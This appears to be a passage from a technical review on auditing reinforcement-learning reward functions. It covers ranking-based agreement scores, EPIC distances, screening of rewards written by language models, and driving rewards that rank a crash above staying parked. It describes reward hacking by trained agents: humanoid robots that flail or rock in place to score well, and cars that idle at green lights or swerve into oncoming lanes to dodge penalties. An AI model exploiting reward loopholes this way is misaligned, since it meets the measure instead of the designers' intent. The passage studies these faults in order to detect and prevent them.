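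The second condition matters because this kind of shaping subtracts the starting state's potential from the return. In the earlier commute, a trip from home has a true return of −2, and a trip from the bridge has −1. Shaping adds 6 points to the first and 3 to the second, so their returns become 4 and 2, and the trip from home now ranks higher. An auditor should therefore compare only drives that begin in the same place and in the same traffic.

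The result for constants doesn't hold for tasks that can end early. In an endless task, a constant c adds the same amount, c/(1 − γ), to every return. In the grid world, it adds more to longer runs and can change how the runs rank, in which case the score would correctly change too.

The score depends on both the reward function and the discount factor. With a penalty of 600, CARLA's halfway crash ranks below the parked car at γ = 1 but above it at γ = 0.99, so the same reward function can get different scores.

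### How many trajectories a person has to rank

The score requires a consistent set of human comparisons between trajectories, though the person need not compare every pair. It doesn't require a trained agent or a true reward function. Muslimani and colleagues recommend using trajectories that show clearly different behaviour, and collected theirs from agents at different stages of training on different reward functions. Human demonstrations would also work.

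To find out how many trajectories were enough, the study scored 54 reward functions for Hungry Thirsty, a small grid task in which an agent has to drink before it can eat. It compared the scores from small sets of trajectories with the scores from 1,200 trajectories, repeating each comparison 50 times.

| Trajectories ranked | Possible pairs | Average correlation with the scores from 1,200 |
|---|---|---|
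| 10 | 45 | 0.80 |
| 12 | 66 | 0.83 |
| 25 | 300 | 0.93 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 0.98 |

Twelve trajectories seem a reasonable compromise for a task this small, although the correlation had a standard deviation of 0.1 across different sets of 12. Driving would probably need more, because it can go wrong in more ways, some of them rare. The rankings in this test came from the task's true score, so they lacked the inconsistencies of human judgement.

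### Choosing between two reward functions

The same paper tested whether the score helps people choose between reward functions. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners saw a ranking of 12 Hungry Thirsty trajectories, presented as an expert's but generated from the true score. They repeatedly chose which of two reward functions fitted the ranking better. Each person worked under all three conditions in the table. A choice counted as correct if agents trained on the chosen function did better on the true score.

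| Information shown | Correct choices | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions | 65% | 3.19 |
| The functions and their scores | 93% | 1.96 |
| The functions, their scores and a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Without the score, six of the 11 participants did no better than chance. Participants also tended to finish faster with the score, but that difference was not statistically significant and doesn't include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

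This was a fairly easy test of the agreement score. In 11 of the 12 pairs of functions, agents trained on the better one stayed fed for an average of 30 to 52 steps out of 200, and agents trained on the other for fewer than two. The expert's ranking and the definition of a correct choice also both came from the true score. The study therefore shows that the agreement score helps people avoid very bad functions when the ranking is accurate, but not that a small difference in that score means much.

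### Tuning weights by hand

Writing a reward function is harder than choosing between two finished ones. In the 2026 Lunar Lander study by Muslimani and colleagues, five practitioners set the weights without seeing the score, and their agents landed on the pad in 20 per cent of test runs. Six others saw the score after every adjustment, and their agents landed on the pad in 63 per cent. The group that saw the score also reported a lower workload (2.81 against 4.07 on a seven-point scale), though they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average.

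The difference in landings is statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.04 on a one-sided test). The individual results, which the paper's appendix lists, are more informative than the averages. Grouping all 11 final functions by their scores gives this:

| Score | Functions | Landings on the pad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 to 0.81 | 3 | 60%, 100%, 99% |
| 0.61 to 0.73 | 5 | 0%, 100%, 99%, 0%, 17% |
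| 0.24 to 0.42 | 3 | 0%, 0%, 0% |

Low scores reliably indicated a poor reward function, and high scores were fairly reliable evidence of a good one. Scores in the middle were almost uninformative. Agents trained on one function that scored 0.61 never landed on the pad, while those trained on another that scored 0.62 always did.

The function with the 17 per cent landing rate scored 0.73. Its designer set seven of the eight weights to zero and gave 1,000 points for a safe landing. This reward ranks trajectories sensibly but gives an agent little to learn from, because it comes only at the end of the task.

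### Training a reward function on the score

Adjusting weights 44 times is tedious, so the 2026 paper also had a program do it. A learning algorithm can't easily maximise a count of pairs, because the count doesn't move until a pair changes order. The paper therefore substitutes a smooth version, Soft-TAC, which is the average over all pairs of

y × tanh(α(G(τ₁) − G(τ₂)))

Here y is 1 if the person preferred the first trajectory and −1 if they preferred the second. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and α controls how steeply. As α grows, the value of each agreement approaches 1 and that of each disagreement approaches −1, so the score approaches the original score for pairs without ties.

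The usual method, cross-entropy loss, gives the largest gradients to the pairs that the current reward function gets most wrong. Soft-TAC gives those pairs almost no gradient, because tanh is nearly flat there. This is an advantage if most of those pairs are mislabelled.

| Task and measure | Soft-TAC | Cross-entropy | Task's default reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander, landings on the pad | 70% | 50% | 100% |
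| Reacher (a robot arm), return under the default reward | −23.3 | −30.6 | −3.5 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot), return under the default reward | 1,011 | 991 | 2,540 |
| Gran Turismo 7, lap time | 270.7 s | 277.7 s | 276.0 s |

The difference between Soft-TAC and cross-entropy is statistically significant only in the racing game. There, each method learned a single weight, on progress along the track, from 1,429 comparisons in which the faster lap was always preferred. Soft-TAC set the weight to 7.0 and cross-entropy set it to 0.5, against a default of 1.0. In the other three tasks, both methods did much worse than the reward function that came with the task.

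The paper proves that Soft-TAC's best reward function stays the same even if some labels are wrong, provided that each label is more likely right than wrong. However, the proof lets α grow without limit, while the experiments set it to 1. Ignoring large errors also creates a problem for driving. CARLA's published function scores the halfway crash 501 points above the parked car. At that difference tanh is practically flat, so a correct label on that pair would barely change the weights unless somebody rescaled the returns first.

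### Distances between reward functions

Before the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, researchers had methods for comparing two reward functions. The best known is Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. EPIC compares the rewards for individual transitions in two stages.

The first stage removes any potential-based shaping. For a move from state s to s' by action a, it replaces the reward R(s, a, s') with

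R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − γR(S, A, S')]

where the capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. If shaping has raised every reward for leaving s by 5 points, it has also raised the average reward for leaving s by 5, and the subtraction removes it. The second stage takes the correlation ρ between the two adjusted functions over a sample of transitions and converts it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). Equivalent functions have a distance of 0, unrelated ones about 0.71 and exact opposites 1. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains, ignoring scale, constants and shaping makes sense because none of them changes which policies are best.

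Gleave and colleagues also prove that a small distance limits how much return an agent can lose by optimising one function instead of the other. The guarantee depends on the sample covering the transitions that the best policy for each function makes. They tested this in a simulated maze, with transitions from an agent moving at random, an expert and a mixture of both. An agent trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2.

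| Reward function | Distance, random moves | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Trained agent's true return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 |
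| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the four learned functions, a smaller distance from the true reward corresponded to a better trained agent on either sample. Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to mislead. It matches the true reward everywhere except near one remote spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. Random moves rarely reach that spot and the expert has no reason to go there, so Mirage has a smaller distance than any learned function on either sample. But the agent trained on it performs about as badly as the worst of the others.

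A more basic problem for auditors of driving papers is that EPIC measures distance to a reference reward function, and driving has none. EPIC is more useful on benchmarks, where the true reward is known, but it has problems there too. Its first stage pairs states at random, including states that no real transition connects, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that a learned reward function gives inaccurate values for transitions unlike its training data. Across the robot tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, closeness to the reference reward had almost no correlation with how well the trained agents did.

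### Screening candidates before training

Systems that use a language model to write reward functions produce many candidates, and training an agent on each takes a lot of compute. Ranking checks can rule out some candidates before training. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that does this.

CARD has no recorded runs against which to check the language model's first reward function, so it trains an agent on that function and sorts the resulting runs into successes and failures. It then applies each revised function to those runs. Ideally, every success would outscore every failure, but CARD accepts a function that gets more than 80 per cent of the order right. Otherwise, it skips the training and sends the language model details of the misordered runs. On a door-unlocking task, the model responded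 to this kind of feedback by adding a large reward for finishing, and the success rate rose markedly.

CARD's reward functions matched or beat expert-written ones on 10 of 12 robot-arm tasks. CARD used about 14,000 language model tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, an earlier system that trains an agent on every candidate. Most of that reduction comes from writing fewer candidates, not from the screening.

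The check has a weakness, because it compares the average reward per step instead of the total. Sun and colleagues chose the average because successful runs end early and failed ones can collect more reward just by lasting longer. But an agent trained on the total can exploit exactly that. Two reward functions from the earlier grid world show the problem:

| Reward function | Average per step: direct route | Average per step: never arriving | Total: direct route | Total: never arriving |
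|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −1 | −1 | −4 | −100 |
| +1 for a step towards the goal, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 50 |

The first function is sound but fails the check because the averages tie. The second passes even though it trains an agent never to arrive. Discounting each reward, as CARD's formula does, doesn't help, because at γ = 0.99 the sound function gives the failed run the higher average. Comparing totals instead would give the right result in both cases.

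*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to screen reward functions. A language model writes a batch of them, and the system trains agents only on those with the highest scores. Another model compares the trained agents using video and driving data, and the system adds its choices to the comparisons for the next round. The resulting agents were competitive with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined by hand. Ma and colleagues also use averages per step, which is easier to defend in a long race that rarely ends early. Because their score measures agreement with a model's preferences, any mistake the model makes consistently will pass through the filter and may be reinforced in each round.

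### Which pairs go into the test

A score from any of these methods depends on the choice of trajectories, so it means little without a description of them. In the CARLA example, the published function would have scored a perfect 1 if the passenger had ranked only the normal arrival, the safe stop and the parked car. Adding three more drives lowers the score to 0.21.

A sample of drives is most likely to omit rare disasters. A well-trained car may drive thousands of kilometres without hitting anyone, so a random sample of its drives will probably contain no collisions, in which case the agreement score can't reflect how the reward function ranks them. Badly trained agents crash often, so including drives from early in training is an easy way to add collisions to the sample.

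The score still gives a collision in the set no more weight than any other drive. Two functions that each get one pair wrong out of 100 both score 0.98, even if one ranks a slightly slower arrival above a faster one and the other ranks running over a pedestrian above waiting at a crossing. A designer could give more weight to pairs on which people feel strongly, in line with how Knox and colleagues judge severity. It may be simpler to list a few pairs that a function must get right whatever its score. At the least, an auditor should publish the contradicted pairs next to the score. In the 2025 study, 73 per cent of participants preferred the version with the plot, and one explained that it showed which trajectories were out of order.

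The human rankings can also be wrong, or at least specific to one person, and the score is only as reliable as they are. When two raters in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* judged videos of robots, their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the robot had completed the task but only 0.54 on whether it had moved naturally. The Lunar Lander specialist preferred a quick crash to hovering before an inevitable one because it saved fuel, which is sensible for an empty spacecraft but would be unacceptable in a car. In the racing game, Muslimani and colleagues trained one reward function on rankings that favoured aggressive driving. It learned a collision penalty of nearly zero, as those rankings implied, and cars trained on it hit their opponents more often than cars trained on the default reward.

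### Generating dangerous situations

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* recommends programs that generate critical traffic scenarios, which could supply the missing disasters. These programs create or modify scenarios until a driving agent gets into trouble, for example by having another car cut in at the worst moment.

To run a ranking test, the auditor records two different responses to the same scenario, from the same starting point, and asks somebody which was better. The review mentions a scenario that would work well, in which an obstacle blocks the road. One car stops and waits until time runs out, and the other drives into the obstacle. Under the reward function for Chen's roundabout, waiting loses a point a second, while the collision loses about 11 points at once and ends the episode. If the obstacle appears with more than about 11 seconds left, the function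 ranks the crash higher.

Other scenarios could test whether a reward function accounts for the severity of a collision. The review criticises flat penalties because they treat a low-speed bump and a pedestrian hit at high speed alike. Isele's function subtracts 10 points for either, so two otherwise identical drives would get the same score. Cai's penalty rises with speed, so it would correctly rank the drive with the low-speed bump higher.

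Existing searches look for the weaknesses of one trained agent, which may come from poor learning instead of a bad reward function. They could also miss a fault in the reward function that the agent never learned to exploit. Searching for pairs of drives in which a collision has a higher return than a safe stop would suit an audit better. This search requires a simulator and the published formula but no trained agent, and a person would only have to confirm that the safe stop was better. Because the search collects errors on purpose, its pairs should be scored separately from ordinary drives.

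## Later audits and how far the checks have been taken up

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, the 2024 paper that suggested generating critical traffic scenarios, also examined about 30 published driving rewards. They include rewards from at least five of the survey's ten focus papers, so the two audits partly cover the same formulas. The review sorted the terms of each function into four categories and left out terms that only help an agent learn.

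| Category | Common terms | Main faults found |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A fixed penalty for any collision, in 12 papers | Takes no account of severity or near misses |
| Progress | Speed, distance covered, a bonus for arriving | Some versions reward a car for driving away from its goal |
| Comfort | Penalties for acceleration, jerk or sharp steering | Nine papers have no comfort term |
| Traffic rules | Rewards for staying in the lane, penalties for speeding | No way to relax one rule in order to keep another |

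The review found no industry standard that defines safety or comfort in a form a reward function could use. The prevailing comfort standard, for example, measures the vibration that reaches a passenger's spine. None of the papers adjusted its reward to the driving context. The review also says they consistently overlook fuel and other costs, which agrees with the survey's finding on missing attributes.

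The review's main structural criticism is of how designers combine reward terms. It cites 13 papers that add the terms up, nine that use hand-set weights, five that switch between rewards according to the situation, and one that ranks its objectives in strict order. The review objects that a plain sum gives safety and progress equal weight, but the size of each term already acts as a weight. For example, Isele's function, which the review lists as a plain sum, subtracts 10 for a collision and adds 1 for arriving. An auditor has to add up such numbers over a drive to find out what they imply, and the review calculates no returns.

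The review also conflicts with the survey in recommending that a safety reward include a continuous term for risk, such as the time left before a collision if nobody changes course. Knox and colleagues would probably call that shaping, since a short time to collision is not itself a bad outcome. A designer could reply that near misses frighten passengers, so the term roughly measures an actual bad outcome.

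The review found only one framework in the literature for validating reward functions, the survey's eight checks. It judged the checks hard to apply by hand, but the example it gave, the check for loopholes, is the hardest of the eight.

*Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) automates some of this work. The designer describes the reward function as an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them, and combines it with a model of the vehicle. A program called UPPAAL then searches the combined model for behaviour that breaks a stated rule. One rule forbids any reward from increasing once the situation is unsafe. Another forbids other rewards from making up for a lost safety reward, which is the same fault that lets 500 metres of progress outweigh a crash. When a rule is broken, the designer gets a counterexample and can correct the reward before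 training. The search can cover far more behaviour than a handful of chosen drives, but it finds only violations of the stated rules.

### Humanoid robots that score well without walking

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026, led to an audit of reward functions for robots. The study compares eight systems, six published and two new, in which a language model writes a reward function, trains an agent on it and revises it. Most of these systems choose between candidate reward functions using either the benchmark's success signal or its own reward function, which the study calls the reference reward. A fault in the reference reward can therefore influence every later choice.

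Two of the authors rated 257 video clips of trained agents to see whether high scores meant good behaviour. They judged whether the robot had completed its task and whether it had done so naturally, meaning in the way they expected. They didn't know which system had produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study.

| Benchmark | Clips | Average benchmark score (0 to 1) | Average human rating of completion (0 to 1) | Correlation |
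|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, robot arms | 79 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Gym MuJoCo, simple simulated bodies | 41 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assistax, care robots | 70 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| HumanoidBench, walking and crawling | 67 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two HumanoidBench tasks use reward functions that multiply terms for posture, speed and low effort. Nine of the 67 trained policies exceeded 75 per cent of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The robots flailed instead of walking or crawling as a person would. The raters gave 73 naturalness ratings for this benchmark, all with high confidence, and 70 were the lowest possible.

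To test whether the strange movement was a failure of learning, the team wrote two policies by hand. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned a reference reward comparable to that of the trained policies. The fault therefore lies in the reward functions. Rocking in place is the more convincing case, because the hopping robot may still travel some distance. For the main comparison, the team instead scored these tasks by average forward speed, which would be about zero for a robot that rocks in place.

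The team picked clips to cover a range of scores, so nine out of 67 is not an estimate of how often this happens. Across the four benchmarks, the raters considered 75 clips largely complete and 11 of those unnatural. Two raters are too few to settle questions of taste, and they agreed less about naturalness than about completion. They are probably enough for obvious cases, such as whether a robot rocking in place is walking.

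By contrast, people rated the care robots higher than the benchmark did. From the available camera angle, the raters often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching its target. The scratching policy that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons scored well on the reference reward but poorly on a separate Assistax reward for human preferences. The benchmark therefore already contained a measure that could have exposed the problem with this policy.

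Replacing human raters with a model looks premature. On high-scoring policies, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, while human ratings differed by about 0.23. Some of the model's disagreement may be correct, because a judge who recognises that a robot isn't walking should disagree with a score that counts it as walking.

### Faults that driving researchers found in earlier rewards

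Some of the most useful audits appear in papers that propose a new reward function. *CaRL* examines the reward of Roach, a widely used driving agent whose reward resembles that of Toromanoff's group. Both rewards compare the car's speed with a desired speed, which is zero at a red light. A car waiting at a red light therefore earns the full speed reward with no risk of a collision.

Some agents trained on Roach's reward also learned to wait at green lights so that they would be there for the next red. Many later stopped waiting but still slowed down when approaching a green light. In one example, the car slowed from 4 to 3 metres per second, then accelerated to 5 after passing the light. The survey had found no blatant loopholes in its 19 papers, but one of the reward functions it covered, Toromanoff's, seems to offer the same incentive.

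*CaRL* also criticises a 2023 paper by Lu and colleagues, whose reward consists of penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. The reward has no term for progress, so a car that never moves gets the best possible return as long as other drivers avoid it. Lu's agent still learned to drive because it also trained on human demonstrations, and because the surrounding traffic replayed recorded drives and would run into a parked car.

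Sisask and colleagues audited their own agent by watching recordings of its traffic violations. They attributed about 84 per cent of the 110 red-light violations they inspected to a difference between their simulator's definition and CARLA's. Their simulator penalises a car that touches the stop line while the light is red, whereas CARLA also penalises one that has crossed the line but not fully entered the intersection when the light changes.

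In the other 16 per cent, the car avoided the penalty for crossing the stop line by swerving into the oncoming lane, which the line doesn't cover. Judging by the published formula and the weights used for testing, driving against the direction of a lane subtracts about 0.25 points a second, if the simulator compares the car with the oncoming lane. Waiting loses about 0.05 points a second because it delays the next waypoint. A one-second detour therefore scores better than waiting if the light would stay red for more than about five seconds. Sisask and colleagues propose an additional penalty for driving through the intersection on red.

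They also examined the effect of leaving a term out of their reward. Their map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, so they included no penalty for crossing either line. Of 117 recorded stop-sign violations, 62 per cent involved no other vehicle that the car had to deal with. In another 24 per cent, the car yielded in the wrong place. The remaining 14 per cent were dangerous. A missing attribute can thus go unnoticed most of the time because other terms, here the collision penalty, produce roughly the right behaviour.

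Further tests confirmed that the car was ignoring the lines. The team set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car behind a stop line. None ended in a collision, but the car on the main road gave way in 59 per cent of them. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed who yielded in only one of the 63.

### The crash test on newer driving rewards

Three of these papers give enough of a formula to calculate the returns for a crash, a parked car and an arrival, though none of the papers reports those returns. The table uses undiscounted returns and assumes the crash happens halfway through the drive.

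| Reward function | Crash | Idle | Success | Is the crash ranked below idling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CaRL*, CARLA version | 49 | 0 | 100 | No |
| *CaRL*, nuPlan version | 49.6 | 60 | 100 | Yes |
| Sisask and colleagues, 40-second route | −0.9 | 0.1 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Sisask and colleagues, 100-second route | 0.8 | 0.3 | 5.5 | No |
| Highway reward written by a language model, first version | 19 | 0 | 40 | No |
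| The same reward after one revision | 19.4 | 32 | 40 | Yes |

In the CARLA version of *CaRL*, completing a route earns 100 points and a collision subtracts 1. A drive that ends in a crash therefore scores higher than staying parked once the car has covered more than 1 per cent of the route, or 10 metres on the one-kilometre training routes. The penalty would have to be about 11 million points to match the crash rate of the average 16- or 17-year-old driver.

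The penalty is deliberately small because, as *CaRL* explains, early in training, when the agent still crashes often, a larger one could penalise it for starting to drive. Knox and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, but they would raise the penalty as the agent improved, whereas *CaRL* keeps it at 1. The paper argues that arriving without an infraction gives the best score on both the reward and the benchmark. That holds for a perfect driver, but the trained agent completed an average of 82 per cent of its test routes, so how the reward ranks failures still mattered.

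In the nuPlan version, a small addition to the reward changes the result. Scenes in this simulator last 15 seconds, and cars that finished their route early gained nothing more by avoiding a collision. The team found that agents drove aggressively, so it added a bonus for every step without a collision or other terminal infraction. Progress now contributes up to 40 points and survival up to 60. A parked car gets the whole survival bonus, so it scores higher than a car that crashes halfway.

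The correct ranking is easily reversed, though. A crash after more than about 60 per cent of the scene still scores higher than staying parked. The training discount of 0.99 per step also reverses the ranking, giving the halfway crash 35.1 and the parked car 31.1. Even without discounting, the indifference point is only 0.21, or nearly four crashes for every completed drive. *CaRL* also relies on the discount to encourage earlier arrival, because its reward has no term for it.

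### Rewards with different weights for every car

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained the Gigaflow policy on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving among copies of itself. Gigaflow gives each simulated car its own reward weights, so it has no single reward function to audit. Sisask and colleagues adopted the approach, and the table uses their formula with the weights they chose for testing.

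On a 40-second route, about the longest used in training, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has earned about 1.1 points by the halfway mark. Crashing there loses 2 points, so it ranks below staying parked. On the survey's standard one-kilometre route, which takes 100 seconds at that speed, the car has earned about 2.8 points by halfway, so crashing there ranks above staying parked. The verdict on this reward function therefore depends on route length, which hardly affected the survey's verdicts.

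During training, the collision weight is spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the 40-second route, a crash earns a higher reward than staying parked whenever the weight is below about 0.5, so roughly half of the simulated cars have a reward that fails the test. Sisask and colleagues wanted some careless drivers in the traffic, and training produced them. In 49 per cent of collisions, at least one of the cars had a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19 per cent expected if weights had no effect.

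The penalty for leaving the road had a more limited effect. Cars left the road more often when the penalty's weight was very low, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no difference. This supports part of the objection that a perfect learner would reach its destination. Once the penalty for a crash exceeds anything the agent could gain from it, a harsher penalty may not change what the agent does in familiar conditions.

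Later self-play papers have kept the method of randomising reward weights. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) randomises the weights of terms for collisions, traffic rules, progress and comfort, with a small penalty per step to discourage stalling. It lists each weight's range during training and the value used afterwards. An auditor needs the later value to test how the trained car drives. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) points out that Gigaflow's approach still requires reward design, because someone has to search for a good distribution of weights.

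The same paper compared a simple reward (reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road) with one that added shaping for comfort and lane alignment. It tested the trained planners both among copies of themselves and among cars controlled by a standard car-following rule. The gap in at-fault collisions between the two kinds of traffic was larger with the complex reward, possibly because the extra terms led the planners to learn habits that worked mainly among copies of themselves.

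### Citing the survey and running its checks

The last two rows of the table come from *Generating and Evolving Reward Functions for Highway Driving with Large Language Models* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Their system prompts a language model to write a reward function, trains an agent on it and feeds the results back to the model. An agent succeeded in a test if it avoided a collision for 40 decision steps. In 100 test scenarios at each of three traffic settings, agents trained on the resulting rewards had a success rate 22 per cent higher on average than those trained on the simulator's expert-written reward.

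Han and colleagues print one of the model's revisions. The first version scores each step by the lowest of three terms, for avoiding a collision, keeping a good speed and keeping to the right. A stationary car has a speed score of almost zero, so it earns almost nothing and scores well below a car that crashes halfway through. The revised version is a weighted sum that gives 0.6 of a point for each step without a crash and 0.2 for each of the other terms. A stationary car now earns 0.8 points a step and scores higher than the car that crashes, assuming that a crash ends the episode.

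The revision corrected the ranking, but apparently by accident. Stopping on a highway isn't a realistic safe option, so a slow car in the right-hand lane would be a better comparison. Still, the system could have run such a test on every candidate with almost no compute before training on it for 20,000 steps.

Han and colleagues cite the survey as background on how hard it is to design rewards by hand, and *CaRL* cites it for much the same purpose. Neither paper reports running any of the eight checks on its own reward, and the 2024 review describes the checks without applying them. Sisask and colleagues and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* do not cite the survey.

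There seems to be no count of how many papers have run the checks. These five papers are too few, and their subjects too closely related, to give a rate. The closest figure comes from Booth and colleagues' survey of practitioners, in which two of 24 people had judged their latest reward function by scoring example trajectories.

Counting citations would also miss designers who reached similar ideas in another way. *CaRL* states three principles for its reward: the total available must be finite, the reward must specify what to do and not how to do it, and its best policy must also be best on the benchmark. The first guards against loopholes that give endless reward, and the second against shaping. The reward doesn't strictly follow the second principle, because it also penalises distance from the centre of the lane. *CaRL* includes this penalty because the car otherwise learned to drive without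 any notion of lanes.

Reporting is easier to assess than private testing. *CaRL* gives the reward formula, the discount factor, the events that end an episode and the length of a time step. Only one of the survey's ten focus papers gave all four. Sisask and colleagues give all but the discount factor in their main text. They report that Gigaflow's paper makes conflicting claims about its reward at stop lines, which left them unsure whether they had copied that reward correctly.

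Automated ranking tests have spread further among systems that use language models to write rewards. One such system, CARD, skips training when a candidate reward function ranks too many stored runs in the wrong order. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a simpler test that checks whether a candidate gives an expert a higher reward than a random policy. The check rejected none of about 600 candidates, and the team eventually removed it.

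That result reflects the chosen pair more than the candidates, because a test that compares excellent behaviour with terrible behaviour is easy to pass. By the survey's figures, even the seven driving reward functions that ranked crashing above staying parked ranked arriving above crashing. Faults tend to appear when the test compares two poor outcomes.

### Reward Reports

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed that designers publish a Reward Report, a document explaining what a reinforcement learning system optimises and why. The report covers the feedback the system uses, the performance measures the designers considered, and their reasons for the chosen states, actions and rewards. It also sets out when they will revise it, for example after the system's effects in use become clear.

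The idea builds on model cards and datasheets, which document trained models and the data behind them. Gilbert and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning needs further documentation because its main risks come from how designers specify the task. A regulator who waits to judge the system's behaviour may act too late. For self-driving cars, somebody has to decide what good traffic flow means before training starts, and that decision affects people who never ride in one.

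Gilbert and colleagues want the reports to be part of outside oversight wherever safety is at stake. They intend them for trade regulators, standards agencies and civil society groups, and want them to be detailed enough for third parties to audit and for people to challenge in court. They compare the future designer to a civil engineer, whom public authorities certify to work on critical infrastructure.

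The survey's eighth check requires the full problem specification and the reasons for it, and a Reward Report also requires a plan for revising the specification. However, a report could explain every choice persuasively and still describe a function that ranks a crash above staying parked. Adding the returns of a few example trajectories would let readers see this without doing the calculation themselves. For *CaRL*, the entry would need only three numbers (49, 0 and 100) and the team's reason for keeping the collision penalty at 1.
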